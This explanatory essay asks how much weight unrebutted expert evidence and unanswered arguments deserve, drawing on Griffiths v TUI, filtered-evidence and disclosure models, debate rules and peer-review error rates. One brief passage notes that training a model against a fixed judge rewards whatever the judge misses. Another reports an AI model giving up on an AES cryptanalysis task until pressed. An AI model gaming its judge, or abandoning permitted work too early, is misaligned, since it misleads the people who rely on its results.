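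Peter Griffiths, his wife and their youngest son took an all-inclusive holiday at a hotel in Turkey in August 2014. He ate a burger at Birmingham airport on the way. He fell ill on the evening of 4 August, two days after arriving, and then began to improve. On 7 August he ate a little of a meal in a nearby town, and on 10 August he fell ill again. A local hospital found several parasites and viruses in a stool sample. He still had stomach trouble at the trial five years later, and it was likely to be permanent. He sued TUI, the company that had sold him the holiday.

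He relied on a short report by Hugh Pennington, a professor of microbiology, to show what had made him ill. Pennington thought the parasite Giardia a much likelier cause than the other organisms in the sample. He noted that it takes one to fourteen days to produce symptoms, and concluded that contaminated food or drink from the hotel had probably caused the illness. He did not explain why he had discounted the burger or the meal in town. He said that he could not rule out two separate infections, but did not elaborate.

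TUI had several chances to contest this. It obtained a report from its own microbiologist but chose not to use it. It also wanted to use a gastroenterologist's report, but it missed the deadline and the court refused permission. It sent Pennington ten written questions, which gave him no clear notice of the criticisms it later made, and it did not ask him to come to the trial. On the afternoon before the one-day hearing, TUI's barrister served a document setting out the gaps in the report. By then it was too late for Griffiths's lawyers to call Pennington to fill them.

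Judge Truman, in the County Court, believed everything Griffiths and his wife told her, but agreed with TUI about the gaps. She said a court is not a rubber stamp, and dismissed the claim. If he had won, she would have awarded £29,000 for his suffering, plus some costs of care and medication.

In *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd* (2020), Mr Justice Martin Spencer of the High Court reversed the trial judge's decision. He held that when nobody has contradicted an expert's report, undermined its facts or cross-examined its author, the judge may check only that the report meets certain minimum standards. Under his rule, a judge could reject a single sentence of bare opinion, but could consider the quality of the reasoning only once somebody had contested the report. This is close to Dung's rule, but adds a test of the report's form.

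In *Griffiths v Tui (UK) Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal restored Truman's decision by two to one. Lady Justice Asplin objected that Spencer's rule would make a court accept a report that followed the required form even if only nonsense supported its conclusion. She held that Griffiths had to prove his case, and that TUI could save its criticisms for the closing speech as long as it did not accuse Pennington of dishonesty. Lord Justice Nugee added that uncontradicted evidence may be compelling or inherently weak, and that a judge has to decide which. Lord Justice Bean dissented, saying that courts should not allow "litigation by ambush".

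The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Bean. Lord Hodge held that a party must generally cross-examine an opponent's witness on any important point that it wants the court to reject, and that this applies to experts as well as witnesses of fact. Lawyers call this the rule in *Browne v Dunn*, after an 1893 libel case in which a barrister asked the jury to disbelieve witnesses without having challenged their account while they gave evidence. Hodge traced a closely related rule to the trial of Queen Caroline for adultery in 1820.

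On Dung's graph, TUI's closing speech was an attack made when the rules no longer allowed anyone to answer it. Truman found it unanswered and ruled for TUI. Hodge saw no reason to think Pennington would not have explained himself more clearly if TUI had questioned him. Bean made the same point by saying that Truman could properly have dismissed the claim if Pennington had come to court and added nothing under questioning.

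TUI had argued that it never said Pennington was wrong, only that his report did not prove what had caused the illness. In Pollock's terms, it was undercutting the argument. The majority in the Court of Appeal accepted the distinction, but Bean called it hair-splitting and Hodge agreed with him. The distinction is logically sound, since a bad argument may have a true conclusion, but it didn't help TUI, because an expert may have a good answer to either sort of attack and needs a chance to give it.

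Hodge listed seven circumstances in which the rule might not apply:

- The point is trivial or a side issue.
- A witness's account of the facts is plainly incredible.
- An expert asserts an opinion with no reasoning at all.
- The report contains an obvious mistake.
- The facts turn out to differ from those the expert assumed.
- The expert has already had a fair chance to answer the criticism, for instance in writing.
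- The report breaks the court's requirements for expert evidence, if the breach is serious enough.

A judge who knows no microbiology can usually spot an obvious mistake, a missing explanation or a false assumption about what the claimant ate, so the opponent's silence about such flaws matters less. The exceptions sensibly leave these flaws to the judge, who still needs the opponent to point out a subtler mistake about incubation periods. Thin reasoning is a hard case, because a judge can see that steps are missing but not whether an expert could supply them. Hodge distinguished reasoning that looks inadequate from a bare assertion. He called Pennington's report terse and said it left many questions unanswered, but he treated it as reasoning, so the rule still protected it.

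Hodge still weighed the evidence after excluding TUI's late criticisms, because the missing challenge was not enough to win the case by itself. The hospital had found Giardia, which is common in Turkey, and the illness had begun within its incubation period. Griffiths had eaten nearly all his meals at the hotel, and nobody had contradicted his evidence of poor hygiene there. Hodge concluded that this evidence proved the claim on the balance of probabilities.

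### Juries, a bus and a dog

English criminal courts had faced the same problem with juries. In *R v Brennan* (2014), a defendant charged with murder relied on diminished responsibility, and the psychiatric evidence supporting that defence was unchallenged. The jury still convicted the defendant of murder, and the appeal judges substituted a manslaughter conviction. According to the Court of Appeal in Griffiths's case, Lord Justice Davis accepted in *Brennan* that juries, not experts, decide trials, but held that a jury may not depart from unchallenged expert evidence without a rational basis. Judges had once told juries that they were free to reject an expert's opinion even if nobody disputed it. By 2010, the model direction was that jurors would no doubt wish to give effect to undisputed findings, but could reject them for good reason.

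The criminal rule favours the defence. Bean pointed out that a judge may never direct a jury to convict. The jury can therefore acquit even if a prosecution expert goes unchallenged, whereas unchallenged evidence from a defence expert can lead the judge to withdraw a murder charge from the jury. The aim of finding the truth would not by itself justify favouring one side's experts. The rule also reflects the view that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal.

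Bean mentioned another difference, which affects how strongly an opponent's silence counts as evidence. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that might undermine their case, including expert evidence, while defendants in civil cases have no such duty. A defence lawyer who does not challenge a prosecution expert should therefore have seen any doubts recorded in the prosecution's files. Griffiths's lawyers had no right to see the report by TUI's microbiologist, even if it agreed with Pennington's.

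The District of Columbia Court of Appeals took a similar approach in *DC Transit Systems, Inc. v. Simpkins* (1976). Minnie Simpkins, aged 60, fell when a bus swerved to avoid another bus, and a judge sitting without a jury awarded her $9,000 for a permanent injury. The bus company's orthopaedic surgeon had testified that he found no trace of permanent disability. Her own doctor did not testify, but his written report put her disability at 40%. The company appealed, arguing that no equally qualified expert had rebutted the surgeon.

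The appeal court said that it gives only limited deference to a trial judge who rejects unrebutted expert testimony. It had recently reversed two obscenity convictions because the government had not called anyone to contradict experts who testified that the films did not offend community standards. Simpkins still kept her award. The company had agreed to let her doctor's report into evidence, so it could not complain that it had lost the chance to cross-examine him or her. Although the report was only the untested written opinion of a general practitioner, it meant that the surgeon's opinion was no longer unrebutted, and the trial judge could reject it. The court thought the award might well have lacked support if Simpkins had relied only on evidence from herself, her friends and her relatives.

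English judges have since extended Griffiths's case beyond holiday claims. The High Court's *Robert Fitzgerald v CPS* (2024) concerned a dog that had nipped a passer-by's arm while under a court order for attacking another dog. An expert, Helen Howell, examined him and concluded that he would not endanger the public if the owner's brother took charge of him and walked him muzzled and on a lead. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) wrote that it did not dispute her report and that she need not attend the hearing. The Crown Court upheld an order to destroy the dog, remarking that Howell had never observed him in a public place.

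Lord Justice Coulson was not persuaded. The police had been holding Yosser, so Howell could not have watched him in public, and she knew this when she wrote her conclusions. He said that if the point troubled the court, somebody should have asked her about it. He concluded that a court applying the law properly would have spared the dog on strict conditions. The CPS's letter was also better evidence than silence, since it showed that the prosecutors had received the report and decided not to contest it, though they may have done so to save the cost of a hearing.

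The Expert Witness Institute summarised the lesson for lawyers as a rule that courts must accept unchallenged expert evidence unless one of Hodge's exceptions applies. This is slightly stronger than what Hodge wrote, because he called his exceptions examples and made the fairness of the whole trial the test. The rule still affects the outcome of cases. On the blog Civil Litigation Brief, gexall reported in November 2026 that two claimants had won a housing appeal, largely because the trial judge had taken the wrong approach to expert evidence and needed to consider the approach in Griffiths's case.

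### Truth, fairness and finality

Hodge said the rule is meant to be fair to the party who called the witness and to the witness, whose reputation may suffer, and to help the judge assess the evidence properly. Only the last purpose is directly about finding the truth, but it is a substantial reason for the rule, as some invented figures show.

Suppose that criticisms made in a closing speech, when the expert cannot reply, look successful against 80% of flawed reports and 60% of sound but terse ones. A judge who starts at even odds that a report is sound and hears such a criticism should lower that probability only to 43%. Now suppose the expert can answer, and the criticisms still look successful against 70% of flawed reports but only 10% of sound ones. If the criticisms survive the answers, the probability should fall to about 13%. If they fail, or nobody makes any, it should rise to 75%.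 Requiring critics to speak while the expert can reply therefore makes a surviving criticism much stronger evidence that the report is flawed, and the absence of one somewhat stronger evidence that it is sound.

Defenders of the rule can add that a party in court has more means and motive to object than members of the public who might write to a council. TUI had money at stake, specialist lawyers, a microbiologist's report and the right to question Pennington in person. If Pennington's report had a fatal flaw, TUI was well placed to find it and had strong reason to expose it. Its silence is therefore informative in a way that the general public's silence about a dam report is not. Hodge's rule strengthens this point for future cases, because a party that holds back a good objection now risks losing the right to use it.

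The reply is a good one, but it depends on why the opponent kept quiet. TUI chose to do without its microbiologist, which gives some reason to suspect that his report would not have helped the company. Its gastroenterologist was absent because of a missed deadline, which has no bearing on whether Pennington was right. TUI may have decided not to cross-examine Pennington because it hoped to win on the burden of proof and did not want to give him a chance to repair his report. A judge who wants to know what made Griffiths ill should give these silences different weights, but they look much the same on the court file.

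Cost also weakens the opponent's incentive to challenge a report. Questioning an expert in court is expensive, so in a small claim a rational defendant may let a doubtful report pass. TUI warned that the rule would make low-value claims costlier to defend. Hodge answered that a defendant can put its criticisms to the expert in writing, and that a focused cross-examination need not take long. But a defendant who cannot afford an expert may not know what to criticise. The rule is flexible about proportionate cost, but it includes no test of how well equipped the silent party was to find a flaw.

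Some of the rule's benefits have little to do with truth. English judges normally decide only the disputes the parties bring them and do not investigate facts that both sides admit. This lets trials end and holds each side to its own choices. Hodge also endorsed the concern that if courts let parties attack uncontested reports in closing speeches, experts would write longer reports to protect themselves and trials would cost more. These reasons for a court to act on Pennington's conclusion would be equally good if he were mistaken.

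Holding a party to its choices is easiest to justify when that party bears the loss. TUI chose not to question Pennington and had to pay. In Yosser's case the CPS chose not to question Howell, but the people the dog might bite had made no such choice. The same would be true of anyone living below the dam if the council refilled the reservoir because a rival engineering firm had let the deadline for objections pass. Coulson's suggestion of putting any remaining doubt to the expert and waiting for the answer suits such cases better than either accepting the report or setting it aside.

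## Arguments chosen by someone who wants to win

Court rules determine who has to answer an argument, but the parties choose which arguments and experts the judge hears. Suppose the firm that wrote the dam report will also get the contract to refill the reservoir. Every statement in the report may be true, but the firm chose which measurements to mention and which version to publish. It may have picked this version because critics would find it hard to fault.

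### What the speaker left out

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer can't inspect the box. If she raises her estimate of the odds after every true remark, and the arguer has enough signs to choose from, he can convince her that the box holds a diamond even if it doesn't.

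She can protect herself by asking what he would have said if the facts had been different. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

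| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 89% |
| Wanted to suggest a bias to heads, and picked three heads at random from those that came up | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

If the speaker chose which three flips to report before seeing the results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, making them 8 to 1. If he reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16. If he only wanted to show some heads, his report shows that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads, but also 70% of the time with one that favours tails. The council is in a similar position if the engineers drilled ten boreholes and describe three good ones.

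An earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, compares the arguer, whose conclusion depends only on which owner paid him more, with a curious inquirer. The inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the boxes, because the inquirer examines the signs before writing it down. But Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. The arguer's blue stamp is still evidence. A councillor who has opposed the dam for years probably already knows the best arguments on her own side, so she has no reason to assume the firm is hiding others.

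Readers of the essay disagreed about how to make the correction. One suggested that the buyer should lower her estimate as soon as she knows she is listening to an advocate, then give each of his points full weight. Another argued that if lightning killed the arguer just after he announced which box he favoured, her estimate should still be about 50%, because she would have heard no evidence. This commenter suggested instead comparing the arguer's case with the case he could have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. Yudkowsky agreed that the correction comes later and said her estimate should rise with each point, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because she then knows he has nothing to add.

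### Testing arguments in private

An advocate can also choose an argument because it is likely to survive criticism. Suppose critics have a 0.9 chance of catching a flawed report and never fault a sound one. If the firm writes one report and publishes it, silence from critics is 10 times as likely if the report is sound as if it is flawed. A councillor who began at even odds should then be 91% confident that the report is sound.

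Now suppose that the firm, if it has no sound argument, writes 20 flawed reports. It shows them privately to critics much like the ones who will read the published version, and publishes one that they fail to refute. Each draft has a 0.1 chance of going unrefuted, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. A firm with a sound argument would simply publish it, and nobody would refute it. The council would therefore see an unrebutted report with probability 1 if the firm had a sound argument and 0.88 if it did not, a ratio of only about 1.1.

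| Flawed drafts tested | Chance that at least one passes | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 50% |

The critics are just as competent in the last row as in the first, so the council cannot detect the problem by checking their qualifications. Even a suspicion of private testing makes an unrebutted argument much weaker evidence. If a firm without a sound argument has a 10% chance of testing 20 drafts, and otherwise publishes a single untested one, the ratio falls from 10 to 5.6. If the chance is 50%, the ratio falls to 2.

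This calculation assumes that critics miss each draft's flaw independently. If all 20 drafts rely on the same bad survey, critics who spot the problem in one will probably spot it in the rest, and extra drafts help the firm much less. The calculation also assumes that the public critics miss exactly what the private ones missed. If the public critics are equally good but miss different flaws, they have a 0.9 chance of exposing the flaw in the published draft, and their silence again gives a ratio of 10. The council should therefore look for reviewers whose reactions the firm could not have tested in advance. It could also ask for every draft and the comments on it, although it would need a way to check that it had received them all.

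Testing arguments in private used to take a lot of work, because one person had to write the drafts and another had to read them. With AI models, both take little effort. Training a model against a fixed judge can have a similar effect to private testing, even if nobody intends it, because training rewards whatever the judge fails to fault.

A councillor should make this correction only once. If she has already lowered her starting odds because the firm chose the one argument that survived from 20 drafts, she shouldn't also lower the likelihood ratio for the same reason.

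### When withholding gives the advocate away

A judge can sometimes use an advocate's selectiveness against him. Suppose a laboratory has graded the dam's foundations from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that each grade was equally likely beforehand. Only the firm has the certificate stating the grade, which it can show or withhold but cannot alter. The higher the council's estimate of the grade, the more water it will allow in the reservoir and the more the firm will earn.

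If the council assumes that a silent firm has the average grade, 3, any firm with a 4 or 5 will show its certificate. The silent firms then have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a firm with a 3 does better by showing its grade. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a firm with a 2 will show its grade too. The council should conclude that a silent firm has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

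Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can hide them but not misstate them. The result holds in equilibrium, where neither the salesman nor the buyer could do better by changing strategy alone. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. But a rational buyer who understands his strategy must be right on average. Since her estimates are never too low, they can never be too high either, so she ends up with the estimate she would have made from the full facts. Milgrom calls her attitude "extreme skepticism".

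The dam example depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The firm cannot forge a certificate. | Every firm shows a 5, and the council learns nothing. |
| The council knows that the firm has a certificate. | If only half of all firms have one, silence suggests an average grade of about 2.6, and firms with a 1 or 2 can hide among those with no certificate. |
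| The council knows what the certificate could have shown. | It cannot ask for a grade on a hazard it has never heard of. |
| The council knows what the firm wants. | A firm that secretly hopes for a demolition contract might be hiding a 5. |
| The council thinks about the firm's motives. | If it assumes a 3 whenever it sees nothing, it overrates every firm with a 1 or 2. |
| Showing the certificate costs nothing. | A firm will not pay to prove a grade barely better than the one the council already assumes. |

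For a judge who lacks expertise, the hardest assumption to meet is usually that she knows what the advocate could have shown. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors should affect her choice of treatment and depends on a doctor who may earn more from one of the options. An omission can't make her suspicious if she doesn't notice it. The council is better placed when it knows of a standard test, because it can ask for the log of every borehole even if it can't follow the 100 steps. It can then hold a refusal against the firm even if no critic has spoken.

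Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If the firm may present three of ten borehole scores and chooses a 9 and two 8s, the council should assume that the other seven boreholes scored 8 or less.

### When an opponent has the same evidence

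Extreme scepticism requires a judge who thinks carefully about motives. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), asked when competition between advocates could substitute for such scepticism. They found that a sophisticated judge who knows the relevant factors and the parties' interests may not need competition. For a judge without these advantages, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

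The laboratory certificate shows why. Suppose farmers who live below the dam also have a copy of it, and they want the dam to stay empty. The council infers nothing from silence and assumes a grade of 3 until someone shows otherwise. If the true grade is 4 or 5, the firm gains by producing the certificate, and if it is 1 or 2, the farmers gain by producing it. If nobody produces it, the grade is 3 and the council's assumption is right. The council never has to think about anyone's motives, because whenever its assumption is wrong, one side gains by correcting it.

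This works only if both sides have the certificate, can prove the grade at no cost, and disagree about every mistake the council could make. If only the firm has a copy, or if it pays the farmers to keep quiet about theirs, the naive council will overrate foundations with a grade of 1 or 2. Replacing the farmers with a second engineering firm that wants the refilling contract does not help. The two firms compete, but neither wants the council to learn that the foundations are poor.

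The council must also be able to understand the correction, which is much easier with a grade on a certificate than with an error in step 61.

According to Yudkowsky, most legal systems rest on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them the two have a motive to present all the evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but not when a problem has many sides or an answer that neither party has thought of. In the dam dispute, the firm and the farmers may both have no reason to mention that a smaller reservoir would be safe.

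### Debates with room for two points

Even if both sides know everything, the judge may not have time to hear it all. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) examines which rules of debate would then produce the fewest wrong decisions.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, five equally important facts each support one side or the other. For the dam, these could be five test results, each favouring either the firm or the farmers. The right decision is to side with whoever has at least three. The firm and the farmers know all five results, but the council knows none. Nobody can lie, and each side can cite only results in its own favour. The council has time to hear two results in total. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations of results lead to the wrong decision.

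If only the firm speaks and wins by citing any two favourable results, the council goes wrong in 10 cases, namely all those in which the firm has exactly two. A cleverer rule puts tests 1, 2 and 3 in one group and tests 4 and 5 in another, and requires two results from the same group. A firm with three favourable results can always meet this requirement, while a firm with only two usually can't, so there are 4 errors. If both sides speak at once, with one result each, even the best rule leaves an average of 5 errors. If the firm speaks first and the farmers reply, the best rule leaves only 3. Here is one rule that does so:

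| If the firm cites test | The farmers win only by citing test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the firm cites test 1 and the farmers answer with test 3. The firm wins, even though each side has cited one result of equal weight. If test 2 had favoured the farmers, they would have cited it and won, so their choice of test 3 shows that test 2 favours the firm. The firm now has a 75% chance of deserving to win. If the farmers answer with test 4, they show that tests 2 and 3 both favour the firm, so the firm certainly has a majority. If they cite test 2, as the rule requires, they have an 80% chance of being right.

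Under this rule, neither test 1 nor test 3 is a good answer to the other, so the firm wins if it cites one and the farmers reply with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model contains at least one such pair.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but could use only one. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. These small surveys fit the idea that people take a distant reply as a sign that the speaker has no closer one, although some students may have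 thought that neighbouring cities have similar schools. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore asked 58 others about expert reports on two television channels, with one report for each weekday. About 69% thought a report on Wednesday answered one on Tuesday better than a report on Thursday did.

A council should therefore check whether a reply addresses the claim in dispute. If the firm describes its tests on the east bank and the farmers' engineer responds by criticizing the spillway, the firm's claim about the east bank is still unrebutted.

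The best rule is useful only if everybody understands it, and real judges need rules they can put into words. In the example of the capitals, a natural rule would require the opponent to answer an Asian city with another Asian city, and a non-Asian city with another non-Asian city. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that this rule leaves 7 errors. Letting only one side speak, and asking it for two cities from the same group, leaves 4. Hearing an opponent can therefore make decisions worse if the judge uses a crude test of what counts as an answer.

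Changing what the speakers may say can remove the errors altogether. In one variant, the firm must name three tests that it says favour it, and the farmers win if they can show that one of them does not. If the firm has three such tests, the farmers have no reply. If it has fewer, at least one of its claims must be false, and the farmers can expose it. The council never makes a mistake and checks at most one result. A missing rebuttal is conclusive here, for much the same reasons that Bob's silence was informative in the photograph game.

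### Paying people to look for opposite answers

So far both sides have known the facts from the start. In practice somebody has to look for them, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason to give that work to opponents instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out Dewatripont and Tirole's model and extends it.

Suppose the council can refill the reservoir, demolish the dam or leave things as they are. There may be evidence for refilling and separate evidence for demolition. If the council receives both or neither, it leaves things as they are. It cannot tie pay to how hard an investigator searched or how good the evidence was, so it pays according to its final decision. Each search takes £10,000 worth of the investigator's effort and has a 0.3 chance of finding something.

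If the council pays a single investigator only when it changes course, one search gives the investigator a 0.3 chance of a bonus. Searching for both kinds of evidence raises this only to 0.42, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search adds just 0.12 to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be about £83,000 to make that search worthwhile. On average the council pays £35,000 for £20,000 worth of effort. Even this assumes that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who had already found evidence for refilling would risk losing the bonus by looking for evidence against it.

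The council can instead hire two advocates, one paid only if the council refills the reservoir and the other only if it demolishes the dam. Each has a 0.21 chance of being the only one to find evidence, so a bonus of about £48,000 covers the effort. The council pays £20,000 in total on average, and neither advocate gains by stopping early to protect a discovery.

If an advocate with such a contract reports no evidence, her silence is more informative than that of somebody with no reason to look. But Beniers and colleagues show that the incentive to search can disappear partway through. Once the first advocate finds evidence for refilling, the second can at best persuade the council to leave things as they are, which earns her nothing. She will stop searching, and the council can then learn little from her silence about whether there was anything to find.

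The council could pay both advocates something if it decides to leave things as they are, but then it would sometimes reward people who had done no work. Beniers and colleagues suggest letting one advocate finish before the other starts, and basing the second advocate's contract on what the first found. If there is already evidence for refilling, the council could offer the second advocate about £33,000 for evidence that stops it. This removes the excess pay, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. For the dam report, this approach means paying a reviewer for an objection that stops the project, as well as for winning approval of a rival one.

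### Experts with a stake in the answer

Most advice comes without such a contract. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero argues that an expert's word alone does not justify belief when the expert knows far more than the listener, both of them know this, and the expert's interests give the listener some reason for doubt. Even if this expert is honest and right, the listener could easily have met one who was not, and would not have been able to tell the difference.

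Making experts declare their interests helps less than it might seem. Nearly every expert has something at stake, if only a reputation, and the listener often knows it already. Car owners know that mechanics earn money from repairs, but knowing this doesn't tell them whether their brakes need replacing. Guerrero considers these declarations probably necessary but far from sufficient.

Guerrero proposes a public database of experts with their qualifications and records, including any history of misleading statements or of evading review. Courts, legislatures and journalists could pick experts from it at random. This would address the same problem as private testing. Suppose one engineer in 20 would approve an unsafe dam. A firm that can approach 50 engineers has a 92% chance of finding at least one who will approve it, while a council that draws a single name at random has a 5% chance of getting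 one. The council could also consult a hundred engineers and see how many would approve the dam.

Random selection does not help if the whole profession stands to gain from refilling reservoirs. It may then be possible to give experts a stake in being right. Guerrero mentions the Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing computers for the year 2000, who were in the air when the new year began. Passengers could find this reassuring without following any argument about the software. The council could ask whether the firm's directors would live below the dam.

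## Whether critics looked and could have found the flaw

A competent engineer who examines the report may still find a flaw, however carefully the firm picked it. The council therefore needs to estimate how likely someone competent is to have examined the report, and how likely that examination was to find a flaw if there was one. We assume for now that every critic who finds a flaw reports it and that the council understands the objection.

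Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that an engineer in one town has examined the report, but engineers there find only 30% of flaws. In a second town the chance is only 0.3, but engineers find 90% of flaws. Both councils have a rebuttal probability h of 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.37 in each. If each council then learns that an engineer examined the report and found nothing wrong, the ratio rises to only 1.43 in the first town but to 10 in the second. The first council therefore needs better engineers, while the second needs to find out whether anyone has looked and, if not, pay someone to do so.

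### Age, fame and readership

An argument's age, fame and number of readers are poor substitutes for knowing whether anyone has examined it, though a judge who can't tell may rely on them. Age shows only how long critics could have looked, and most readers want to use an argument rather than test it.

Scott Kominers had taught Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem dozens of times, assigned it in courses at Harvard and built on it in his own research, according to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). In 2026 a verification system built by Axiom Math flagged a gap in the proof, an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Kominers called his colleagues, they said it made sense and that "Aumann knows this". Readers may be justified in trusting a distinguished author, but that trust also gives each of them a reason not to check.

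Even a large readership can miss most of the errors in a paper. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Fame attracts some critics, but a reputation for having survived examination can discourage others from looking. When researchers at Anthropic asked the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks on AES, a cipher in use since 2001, the model gave up in its first runs, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher had to press it several times to look for new ideas before it found an attack on a weakened version, with seven of the cipher's ten rounds, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

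The council can get better evidence by asking what the examiners did. An engineer who has recalculated steps 40 to 60, or corrected a unit in step 12, has at least worked on those steps. A list of 500 people who downloaded the report doesn't show that any of them worked on a step.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Even a reviewer who has read a paper may miss most of its errors. Researchers have measured this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers mention.

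Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. Only 221 (53%) returned a report, and on average they commented on two of the eight. Hiding who wrote the paper did not change how many weaknesses reviewers found, and neither did requiring them to sign their reports. An invited reviewer therefore had about a 13% chance of reporting any given weakness, because 53% returned a report and a report mentioned about 25% of the weaknesses.

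Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They gave one group face-to-face training, another a self-study package and a third no training. Every reviewer received the same three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

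These rates convert into likelihood ratios. If a reviewer has a 0.29 chance of finding a particular flaw and never faults a sound paper, the reviewer's silence is 1/0.71, or about 1.4, times as likely if the paper is sound as if it has the flaw.

| Who looked, and for what | Detection rate | Ratio of one examiner's silence | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a trial report, 39 discrepancies | 5% | 1.05 | 51% |
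| Reviewers in the 1998 trial, eight weaknesses | 25% | 1.3 | 57% |
| *BMJ* reviewers in 2008, nine major errors in the first paper | 29% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Reviewers of an invented paper, conclusions that the results did not support | 32% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Best AI system in Litvak's 2026 test, 100 errors in psychology papers | 71% | 3.4 | 78% |

*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes the experiment with the invented paper, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. The AI system's higher score suggests that a lack of objections from it deserves more weight, but different researchers planted different errors in each experiment, so the rows do not fairly compare people with machines.

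If three *BMJ* reviewers missed errors independently, the ratio would be 2.8 and the belief 73%. Both would be lower if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors or sometimes faulted sound papers.

Counting each error separately may understate how often reviewers recognize a flawed paper, since they need to find only one error. If every reviewer had the same 0.29 chance of finding each major error, independently, only 5% would miss all nine. But *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9, and it would have been about 1.4 if the reviewers were equally able. Some reviewers must therefore have been much better than others. The dam report may also have only one serious flaw, in which case the 0.29 rate for a single error is the right one to use.

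In Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers who gave favourable reviews had noticed less. Biased randomisation was the error that reviewers found most often, and more than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. A council that receives a favourable review should ask what the reviewer checked before treating the lack of objections as evidence that the paper is sound.

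Reviewers also look harder at conclusions they find less appealing. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a study in which Emerson, Warme and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments and were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. If the whole town wants the reservoir back, h may be lower for a report in favour of refilling it than for an equally flawed report against.

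### Arguments that stood for years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the others and then put it back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. With five neighbours, he sometimes made two such swaps at once. The proof stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the two swaps can interfere and leave neighbouring countries with the same colour.

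Heawood refuted Kempe's proof by finding a map on which its method fails, and he used no technique that Kempe's first readers lacked. The 11 years before that therefore show that competent readers may miss a flaw they could have found. The theorem itself is true, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists it among those with proofs that computers have now checked down to the rules of logic.

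The classification of finite simple groups is another true theorem whose published proof had errors. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In 2026 staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the errors the rewrite exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

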